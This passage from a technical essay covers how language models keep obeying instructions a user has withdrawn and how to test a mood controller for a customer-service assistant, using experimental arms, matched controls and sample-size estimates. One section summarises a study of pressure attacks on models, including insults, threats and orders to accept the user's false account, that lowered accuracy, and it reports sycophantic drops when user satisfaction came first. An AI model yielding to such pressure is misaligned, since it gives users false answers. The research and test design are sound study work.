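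Zhu also tested a one-sentence reminder that the user had revoked the requirement. Relapse fell from 13.5% to 8.7% with this reminder, but was 14.0% with an irrelevant one of similar length. One of the statistical tests was borderline, but the effect was in the opposite direction to that of the "do not follow" list. So naming a withdrawn rule isn't always harmful, and a single clear sentence may work better than a list repeated at every turn. A third reminder, which also told the model to keep the code lean and define only the helpers still required, cut relapse to 4.7%. This suggests that it probably helps to tell the model what to do now, as well as what has lapsed.

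### Stronger models had nothing to repair

Zhu also ran the plain conversations on two stronger models. Qwen3-Max didn't relapse in any of 600 runs, and neither did Kimi-K2.7-Code in 594. Their true relapse rates could be as high as about 0.5%, still far below the 40% that Qwen3-8B reached. When Kimi was given the ledger's compiled list, it returned empty replies so often that Zhu couldn't use the results, even after quadrupling the output limit.

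This seriously limits the case for ledgers, since a developer today would probably choose a model closer to these two than to Qwen3-8B. Zhu tested only Python tasks with Chinese-language scripts, so stronger models might still relapse on other tasks or in other languages.

Stronger models still have trouble following active rules. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, obeyed every format rule in only 48.4% of tasks. A ledger may not help much with this, because the models broke early rules no more often than recent ones, which suggests that the difficulty lay in satisfying several rules at once rather than in remembering them.

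### Training the model to keep its own record

Varshney and Yadav's main aim was to make an external ledger unnecessary by training the model. They did this in three stages.

1. They trained the model on examples of three tasks: obeying rules in a single message, writing out the active and withdrawn rules of a conversation, and replying when given the correct lists.
2. The model wrote lists and replies for new conversations. A program kept a turn only if the lists were exactly right, the reply obeyed every active rule, and it obeyed no withdrawn rule that counts towards relapse. The researchers then trained the model on the turns that passed.
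3. They paired good replies with bad ones from the same point in a conversation and applied direct preference optimisation, the method that Soligo and colleagues used to calm Gemma. In about 70% of the pairs, the bad reply obeyed a withdrawn rule. In the rest, it broke an active one.

These are the results on the 300 test conversations, which included six types of rule that the training had left out:

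| Condition | Success, Llama | Persistence, Llama | Relapse, Llama | Success, Qwen2.5-7B | Relapse, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chat | 29.0% | 0.799 | 0.130 | 16.3% | 0.230 |
| Correct ledger, active rules only | 39.0% | 0.877 | 0.148 | 26.0% | 0.244 |
| After stage 2 | 32.7% | 0.853 | 0.246 | 27.7% | 0.220 |
| After stage 3 | 37.0% | 0.834 | 0.094 | 35.7% | 0.144 |

After stage 2, Llama wrote exactly correct lists on 92% of turns when the types of rule were familiar from training, and on 51% in the test with unfamiliar types. Yet its relapse had almost doubled. The model could write that the user had withdrawn the rule against commas and still leave them out.

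Varshney and Yadav explain that the stage 2 filter removed bad replies from the training data, so the model saw only good examples and nothing discouraged a relapse. That explains why relapse didn't fall, but not why it rose. More likely, it rose because the model had learned to obey rules in general, including withdrawn ones. Training on single messages, where no rule is withdrawn, also raised relapse, from 0.130 to 0.164.

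Accidental relapses can't account for most of the rise. A model that obeys more rules writes more restricted text, which might satisfy an old rule by chance. But relapse stayed at 0.148 with the correct ledger, even though that ledger raised persistence further.

Other studies have found the same gap between stating a rule and following it. In Kruthof (2026), seven models from five providers refined research ideas over several turns and could accurately restate constraints they were violating. *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* (2026) describes logic problems in which the ledger is consistent but the model's answer violates it. It recommends checking the answer separately, because checking only the ledger would miss the violation.

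Preference training on 931 pairs, which took 17 minutes, closed much of the gap, cutting Llama's relapse from 0.246 to 0.094. Its lists were no more accurate, so the training changed how the model used them. Training with the good and bad labels swapped in half of the pairs hardly changed relapse, which rules out extra training alone as the cause. When every bad reply broke an active rule instead of obeying a withdrawn one, relapse rose to 0.284.

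Soligo and colleagues also made Gemma's replies calmer by training it on paired replies, but not by training it through imitation. These are only two studies, but both suggest that a model learns to stop doing something mainly from examples of what to avoid.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on conversations in which the user replaces an earlier instruction. The model earns a reward only if its reply satisfies every active instruction. This penalises the model for following an old instruction that conflicts with its replacement, but apparently not for following one that the user has dropped. In the refund letter example, a reply that still avoided commas would earn the full reward.

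On Qwen2.5-7B, stage 2 didn't increase relapse, which was already high, and stage 3 gave a higher success rate and a lower relapse rate than the correct ledger. The gains on Llama were less certain. In a second training run, relapse after stage 3 was 0.097, compared with 0.124 for plain chat, a difference that could be due to chance. With newly worded requests, the ledger produced more successful conversations than the trained model, 40.3% against 34.0%.

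Training also made Llama worse on other tests. Its score on IFEval, a standard test of rules given in a single message, fell from 72.5% to 66.0%. On Multi-IF, where rules accumulate over three turns and the user never withdraws any, its score at the third turn fell from 40.0% to 33.6%. Averaging the weights of the original and trained models undid most of this. The averaged model scored 70.6% on IFEval and succeeded in 41.3% of the test conversations, but its relapse went back up to 0.152. A developer who needs both low relapse and broad ability would need another method, perhaps mixing general examples into the training, which Varshney and Yadav didn't try.

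### Some models keep a stored decision and others reopen it

A controller's record can also contain a conclusion, such as a decision the model made earlier. Lee and Park tested the effect of giving that conclusion back to the model. Their prompt told models to sort a student's dilemma into facts, assumptions ("heuristics") and emotional signals, and then choose an action. In some runs, a program inserted this record into the next request, and Lee and Park counted how often the model then chose a different action.

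The 19 older models changed their decisions between 1% and 85% of the time, depending on the model. Lee and Park suggest that some models treat the record as settled, while others treat it as a new problem to solve.

Most of the twelve newer models were in the first group. On average, the twelve changed their decision 38.5% of the time without the record and 6.9% with it, and six never changed it with the record. Gemini 2.5 Pro still changed its decision 64% of the time with the record. GPT-4.1-mini changed its decision slightly more often with the record (28%) than without it (23%). Lee and Park left GPT-4.1-mini out of the main results because OpenAI had announced its retirement, though they acknowledge that its unusual behaviour was also a reason.

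The benefit of the record may be smaller than it looks. In another comparison, models that answered in free text, with no categories, changed their decision only 8.0% of the time. Much of the improvement from 38.5% to 6.9% could therefore have come from undoing instability that the required format introduced. It isn't clear from the description whether the program fed the free-text answers back, so the 8.0% and 6.9% figures are hard to compare.

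The choice of categories had a large effect. When the record had slots for time, place, participant, activity and object, models changed their decision 41.9% of the time. A developer who gives a model notes about a quarrel should test their exact layout on that model, because a sensible-looking layout can make the replies less consistent.

Lee and Park measured whether decisions were consistent, not whether they were good. In the refund quarrel, these can conflict. If a controller's record contains the decision "this customer is abusive, keep replies short", a model that never reopens a stored decision would apply it consistently at the fourth message but would be wrong to keep applying it at the fifth.

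### From revised rules to insults

The users in these experiments revise rules or ask for decisions. They don't provoke the model, and no program checked whether its replies were warm or defensive. The findings therefore apply to a quarrel between a user and a model only where the model has to track which rules are in force.

An old posture can cause this kind of problem. If "keep your distance" is still in the transcript when the refund customer apologises, the model is in much the same position as Qwen3-8B after the user cancelled a requirement. A small model may keep obeying the old posture even if the controller cancels it. The safest design is to send each posture only with the request it applies to, so it never has to be cancelled. If the developer can't do that, Zhu's reminders suggest telling the model what to do now, such as "reply warmly and help in full", instead of only telling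 it to stop keeping its distance.

The gap between tracking a rule and obeying it probably carries over to controllers that track mood, since an early version of Gubernaut lowered arousal after an apology without restoring the model's openness. Even if a controller records the customer's mood accurately, the developer still has to check what the model writes.

The ledger's success also depends on other features that a quarrel lacks. An apology such as "I'm sorry, that was unfair" doesn't specify which rule to cancel, as "commas are fine after all" does, so the developer has to decide in advance what an apology should change. Checking replies and retrying in a quarrel would also require a judge instead of a program.

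Replacing the conversation with a compiled list would also be risky, because the list could omit the customer's mention of his awful week and his apology, which the model needs to answer him well.

The clean record of Qwen3-Max and Kimi-K2.7-Code shows that a strong model can drop a cancelled instruction without help, at least in code. This result is the hardest to apply because Zhu's scripts contained no earlier replies from the model. Neither model had four turns of its own guarded answers in its context when the user changed his mind.

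## How to test whether state makes the difference

A decisive test has to put those guarded answers into the context and then vary the instructions one feature at a time. Sharma plans to add an arm with a fixed calm instruction, which would be a good start. But if the controller did better than that arm, the result wouldn't show whether the stored record made the difference, because the controller also repeats its advice at every turn and matches it to the latest message.

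### Seven arms

Suppose the train company's developer runs the experiment on her refund assistant. All seven arms use the same model, company prompt and settings, and differ only in the text that a program adds:

| Arm | Added text |
|---|---|
| Plain prompt | none |
| Calm instruction | one fixed text at the start: stay calm and factual under attack, and help fully and warmly once the customer makes peace |
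| Repeated instruction | the same text after every customer message |
| Rule in words | after every customer message, a fixed text with all the controller's postures and the rule for choosing between them |
| Memoryless controller | after every customer message, a posture chosen from that message alone |
| Full controller | after every customer message, a posture chosen from the message and the stored state |
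| Yoked | after every customer message, a posture that the full controller chose in a different conversation |

The calm instruction covers both the attack and the apology, unlike the message Sharma plans to test. The repeated instruction is as long as a posture and appears in the same place. If repeating the instruction works better than giving the same text once, the gain comes from repetition.

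The arm that states the rule in words gives the model everything the controller has except the program, so it is the most direct test of whether the record is necessary. Part of the text might read: "Start at zero. Add one for each hostile message and subtract one for each civil message. At two or more, give the rule briefly and ignore insults." This text is longer than any single posture because it contains all of them, so the developer should pad the other repeated texts to match, using neutral company information.

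The program removes each added text before the next request, so old postures can't accumulate in the transcript. The temperature is the same in every arm, so any difference must come from the text.

The test should also be fair to the memoryless controller. Part of Gubernaut already works without memory, because a single message with negative valence and an intensity above a fixed threshold triggers the inhibiting posture at once, whatever the stored arousal. The memoryless controller should keep this trigger and drop the arousal total. It should also send the recovery text whenever the latest message is an apology. The full controller instead sends that text for a set number of turns after a quarrel, provided the latest message isn't hostile.

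The two controllers then agree on the posture for an open insult and on the posture for an apology. They can disagree on "Wrong. Try again." after two insults, or on an ordinary question after an apology. The scripts need such messages because without them the two arms would receive almost the same text.

An outsider could build these arms without Sharma's unpublished prompts, because Sharma gives the form of the update rule and the gist of each posture, such as responding to the evidence instead of the emotional charge. These arms would test the idea behind Gubernaut, though not the exact product.

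### Borrowed postures

Psychologists call two subjects yoked when the second receives whatever rewards or punishments the first earns, regardless of what the second does. Similarly, the model in the yoked arm receives the same posture texts as often as in the full controller's arm, but their timing comes from a different conversation.

The postures borrowed for the yoked arm must come from a script with a different pattern of attacks. Postures from another run of the same script would arrive at almost the right moments, so the yoked arm would effectively copy the full controller.

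Bad timing can also do harm, as when a yoked model receives "keep your distance" just as the customer apologises. If the full controller beats the yoked arm, the developer should check that it also beats the repeated instruction, which contains no advice meant for another moment. Otherwise she may have shown only that badly timed postures are worse than none.

She should also decide in advance how to interpret the yoked arm. In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026), an experiment with artificial agents that exchange messages, the researchers set their decision rule before looking at the yoked results. To count as present in the yoked agents, an effect had to be at least half as large as in the normal ones. To conclude that there was no evidence of it, the researchers required it to be at most a fifth as large. Each conclusion also had other requirements. The developer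 could likewise decide that timing matters if the yoked arm keeps less than half of the controller's benefit.

### What each explanation predicts

The next table assumes a model that becomes heated under a plain prompt and stays guarded after an apology. Each entry describes the model's replies during the attack, then after the apology. Each column covers one of four possible sources of the controller's benefit.

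| Arm | Wording | Repetition | Reaction to the latest message | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | heated; guarded | heated; guarded | heated; guarded | heated; guarded |
| Calm instruction | steady; warm | increasingly heated; guarded | heated; guarded | heated; guarded |
| Repeated instruction | steady; warm | steady; warm | heated; guarded | heated; guarded |
| Rule in words | steady; warm | steady; warm | steady; warm, if the model can apply the rule | steady; warm, if the model can apply the rule |
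| Memoryless controller | steady; warm | steady; warm | steady; warm | slips between insults; guarded again a turn after the apology |
| Full controller | steady; warm | steady; warm | steady; warm | steady; warm |
| Yoked | steady; warm | steady; warm | uneven; often guarded | uneven; often guarded |

The reaction and memory explanations predict different results only for the memoryless controller, so an experiment without that arm can't separate them. If the full controller beats the memoryless one but only ties with the rule given as a written instruction, memory matters, but the model can get it from the transcript. The full controller has to beat both to show that its record does something a fixed instruction couldn't.

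The benefit will probably have more than one cause, with wording accounting for part of it and repetition for a little more. A model as calm as GPT-5.5 may produce similar results in all seven rows, so the developer should choose models that leave room for improvement.

### A control with everything but the state

The repeated instruction is a matched control, which keeps the incidental features of a treatment but removes the feature being tested. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses one to study facts that change over long conversations. Its benchmark, StateMemBench, has 234 scenarios in which people revise plans about research, shopping or money. Each ends with a question that has a current answer and, usually, a tempting wrong one, such as an outdated value.

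In the treatment, the model first writes up to 250 words of notes. For every value relevant to the question, the notes list the original figure, each revision with its turn number, and the current figure. The model then answers using four rules, one of which is that later values replace earlier ones. The control has the same number of model calls, word limit, answer format and source text, but the model just extracts relevant information into its notes, without histories, turn numbers or rules for settling conflicts.

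Fan and colleagues tried this with six systems for storing or retrieving earlier text. These are the percentages of correct answers with one of them, Mem0, on StateMemBench and an older benchmark, LongMemEval:

| Benchmark and model | No notes | Generic notes | State notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| StateMemBench, Qwen-3.5-9B | 25.0 | 28.3 | 56.7 |
| StateMemBench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 28.3 | 56.7 | 71.7 |
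| LongMemEval, Qwen-3.5-9B | 38.3 | 36.7 | 48.3 |
| LongMemEval, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45.0 | 58.3 | 60.0 |

The last row shows why the control is worth running. State notes raised DeepSeek's score by 15 points, but generic notes raised it by 13. Across all six systems, the state structure added 15 to 32 points on StateMemBench. On LongMemEval, it added 12 to 25 points with Qwen and changed the score by −5 to +5 points with DeepSeek.

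The match is imperfect because the instruction for state notes is 155 tokens longer. Fan and colleagues also designed the note-taking rules around the kinds of mistake that StateMemBench provokes, so the gains on that benchmark are probably larger than a developer would get elsewhere.

The model writes the state notes afresh from the transcript when it answers, under an instruction that never changes, much as in the rule-in-words arm, so the notes are not a controller's record. On the same scenarios with Qwen, every system with state notes scored at least 56.7%, while StateMem, a separate store that Fan and colleagues built to track the same facts, scored 28.3%. Varshney and Yadav got the opposite result when they asked an older 8-billion-parameter model to list its rules, so the rule-in-words arm could succeed with one model and fail with another.

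### Crossing different kinds of pressure

A quarrel mixes insults, false claims and demands, and a developer may want to know which of them a controller helps with. An, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?*, separated such pressures with a factorial design, which tests every combination of several factors. They asked six models multiple-choice questions from a pool of about 30,000. The system prompt made either truth or the user's satisfaction the top priority. The user's message could contain any combination of four pressures:

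- a demand for obedience
- a mild insult to the model's competence
- a promise of trust if the model gives the preferred answer, with a threat to call it useless if it doesn't
- an order to accept the user's description of reality

That makes $2 \times 2^4 = 32$ versions of each question. Every pressure is present in 16 versions and absent in 16, so each answer helps to measure all four effects. For each model, An and colleagues fitted the equation

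$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_S S + \sum_{k=1}^{4}\beta_k D_k + \sum_{k=1}^{4}\beta_{Sk}\,S D_k$$

where $p$ is the chance of a correct answer, $S$ is the system prompt's priority and $D_k$ is the $k$-th pressure. Each factor is −1 or +1, so adding a pressure multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{2\beta_k}$, averaged over the two system prompts. For GPT-5, the order to accept the user's reality had a $\beta$ of −1.80, which cuts the odds by a factor of about 36. The insult had a $\beta$ of −0.14 and cut them by about a quarter. In the other five models, the insult didn't lower accuracy, and in two it was slightly higher with the insult.

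Part of the first effect may be instruction-following, because the message told the model to answer as if the user's description were correct. All six models also date from 2025. Still, an experiment that used only insults could easily miss the kind of pressure that reduces accuracy most.

This design can't test accumulation, because even a message with all four pressures arrives in one turn, before the model has replied to any of them. The transcript contains no irritable answers for the model to build on, and a controller would receive one set of scores and update its state once. The equation also has no terms for pairs of pressures, so it doesn't estimate whether an insult does more harm when it comes with a false claim.

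To test accumulation, the developer can vary how many times the customer attacks before the same final message, using zero, one, four or eight attacks, for example, and filling the remaining turns with civil messages so that every conversation has the same length. She should also vary the order. In *ReplayLens*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of small programs to choose between actions based on past scores. The two programs in each pair made identical choices on the original histories. When they moved intact records to new positions, one program never changed its choice and the other changed 54% to 80% of its choices, depending on the pair. Similarly, two controllers could look the same on standard scripts but differ when the worst insult comes first instead of last.

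### Splitting a conversation before the apology

If the full controller's arm gives the warmest reply to an apology, there are two possible reasons. The controller may have chosen a good posture for that turn, or it may have kept the earlier replies so restrained that the model had little to recover from. To separate them, the developer can save conversations from two arms just before the apology and continue each one under both arms:

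| Who handled the attack | Apology handled under the rule in words | Apology handled by the full controller |
|---|---|---|
| Rule in words | A | B |
| Full controller | C | D |

If B and D are warmer than A and C, the posture at the apology matters. If C and D are warmer than A and B, the benefit comes from the earlier replies. In B, the full controller takes over a saved conversation, so the program must first work out the controller's state from the saved messages.

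Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that any claim about how history affected an agent needs an intervention of this kind. Reading finished transcripts can show that heated replies and cold endings occur together, but not that one caused the other. Pakhomov and Nijkamp suggest changes to a saved history, such as repairing its errors, replacing it with harmless text of equal length, and attributing the same words to a different speaker. The developer could, for instance, replace the model's irritable replies with calm ones and see whether it answers the apology warmly without any controller.

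A saved conversation can differ from the original in ways that are easy to miss. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test program and restored each one five times. In one version of the test, the five copies always agreed with each other but differed from the original run in 9 or 20 of the 24 states, depending on how often the program made tool calls fail. The saved copies lacked the program's current position in its sequence of random numbers. A chat program could also lose the model's private reasoning or the number of recovery turns left. Comparing copies with each other wouldn't reveal this, so the developer should also continue some saved conversations unchanged and compare them with the originals.

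Hosted models can give different replies to the same input, so one continuation per condition is not enough. Xu and colleagues make two calls in every condition and subtract the disagreement within conditions from the disagreement between them. If a model's choice differs between two conditions 50% of the time, but between repeated calls in the same condition 30% of the time, only 20 percentage points are due to the change of condition.

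### Scripts and customers who react

With a fixed script, every arm receives the same messages, so the developer can compare replies turn by turn. But the messages may stop making sense, as when a scripted customer complains that a clear answer was vague. The developer also can't use a script to find out whether a curt posture prolongs the quarrel.

A simulated customer, played by another model, can react to each reply, so the conversations diverge. An arm that calms its customer by turn 4 will face easier messages at turn 6, so its low reactivity at that turn doesn't mean the model handled hostility better. It makes more sense to compare outcomes over the whole conversation, such as how many hostile messages the customer sent and whether he got a usable appeal letter.

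The main comparison should probably use scripts, with reactive customers in a second test. If a simulated customer forgives too readily, every arm will look good, so at least some of the customers in the second test should be people.

### Scoring the replies

The main result has to be measured from the replies, not from a controller variable such as the stored valence that Subaharan used to define recovery. The controller's log is useful for confirming that the program sent the intended postures, a check that would have caught the disconnected sensor in Sharma's practice run.

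The best comparison for the model's reply after the apology is its reply in a conversation that never turned hostile. The developer can have a civil customer make the same final request and measure how much warmer and more complete the reply to that customer is. If the model has fully recovered, the two replies will be equally warm and complete. The judges can measure this only if they score warmth as well as reactivity.

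The scripts should vary the apology. Besides a sincere one, they could include "Sorry you're so bad at your job", an apology followed immediately by another insult, a fourth apology after three returns to abuse, and a customer who stops being rude without apologising. A record of earlier turns is most likely to help in these cases. Sharma acknowledges that the controller can miss a hostile message in a warm tone, because valence measures tone, not intent. "You've been wonderfully useless, thank you" might therefore trigger the recovery posture.

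A model that blandly answered every insult with "I understand" would also get a perfect score for reactivity, without helping anyone. The developer therefore needs a checklist for each script, covering, for example, whether the reply states the 28-day limit, rejects the invented promise of sixty days and drafts the letter. This is especially important because all six models tested by An and colleagues were less accurate when the system prompt put the user's satisfaction first, and a calming instruction could have a similar effect.

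Finally, the developer should record the delay and cost of every arm. A controller like Gubernaut calls the appraiser before each reply and adds a posture to the prompt. Sharma hasn't yet measured the time or the total number of tokens. The rule in words needs no appraiser but adds a longer text to each request, so it isn't obvious which would be cheaper.

### Judges and human raters

The judges shouldn't see the added instructions or know which arm produced a reply, so the developer can remove the instructions, pool the replies from all arms and shuffle them. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), two people rated pooled and shuffled outputs without knowing the experimental condition or the label an automatic system had assigned. The researchers also published the cases where the two disagreed.

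Removing the instructions may not hide them completely, since a classifier in the small study by Liu and colleagues could often recognise the policy from style alone. After the judges score the replies, the developer can ask them to guess which arm each reply came from. If they guess well, their scores may partly reflect how they expect a controlled reply to sound.

Agreement between AI judges doesn't show that people would agree with them. Fan and colleagues had AI judges decide whether wrong answers came from failing to track a change. Two passes by the same model agreed on 78% of 36 cases, and judges from two model families agreed on 69%. On a separate set of 12 cases, two people agreed with each other 10 times, but one agreed with the AI judge only 7 times and the other only 5. Half of those 12 were cases the AI judges had disputed, so the figures overstate how often people and the AI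 judge disagree. They still show that running the same judge twice is a poor substitute for having a person check its decisions.

Sharma plans a small panel of human raters. For the seven-arm experiment, several people should rate a random sample of replies from every arm, including the turns after the apology. If they find the full controller's replies colder than the AI judges do, the developer should trust the human ratings over the AI ones, because her customers are human.

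### How many scripts

Turns in one conversation aren't independent, because they share a transcript, a topic and a customer. If any two turns in a conversation have a correlation of $\rho$, then $N$ turns from conversations of $m$ turns each are worth about

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent turns. Fifty turns from five ten-turn scripts are worth about 14 at $\rho = 0.3$ and between 5 and 6 at $\rho = 0.9$. If the developer averages the scores within each script, as Sharma did, each script contributes a single difference between two arms.

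The number of scripts depends on the size of the effect, $d$, which is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. For an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2} + \frac{1.96^2}{2}$$

scripts. The second term allows for having to estimate the standard deviation from the data. For an effect of half a standard deviation, this gives $31.4 + 1.9 = 33.3$, so she needs 34 independent scripts. If she compares the full controller with three other arms and corrects for making three comparisons, 1.96 becomes 2.39 and the number rises to 45.

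A test with five scripts has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 1.7 standard deviations, and about a 14% chance of detecting one of half a standard deviation. Sharma's five scripts gave significant results because the differences were larger, between 2.0 and 2.8 standard deviations for the three models with published tests. But those tests compared the whole system with a plain prompt. The difference between a controller and a well-written rule is likely to be much smaller, and a test with five scripts would probably miss it.

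Writing new scripts improves precision more than rerunning the same ones. Suppose the true difference between two arms has a variance of 0.2 across scripts, and chance adds another 0.2 in each run. Five scripts with 20 runs each give a standard error of $\sqrt{(0.2+0.2/20)/5} \approx 0.20$. Thirty-four scripts with three runs each involve almost the same number of conversations but give $\sqrt{(0.2+0.2/3)/34} \approx 0.09$. The scripts also need to differ in their complaints, customers and attack lengths, because a script with only the apology reworded, like one of Sharma's five, adds much less than a new one.

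With 45 scripts, seven arms and three runs, the developer would collect 945 conversations per model, far more than Sharma's ten scripted conversations. But a program can run them without supervision, and writing 45 good quarrel scripts may well take longer than running the conversations.

A non-significant result wouldn't by itself show that the record is useless, so before the experiment the developer should choose the smallest difference that would justify a controller, perhaps 0.2 points on the five-point scale. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.5 points across scripts, 45 scripts give a 95% margin of error of about 0.15 points. An average difference close to zero would then rule out a benefit of 0.2 points, and she could leave the controller out.
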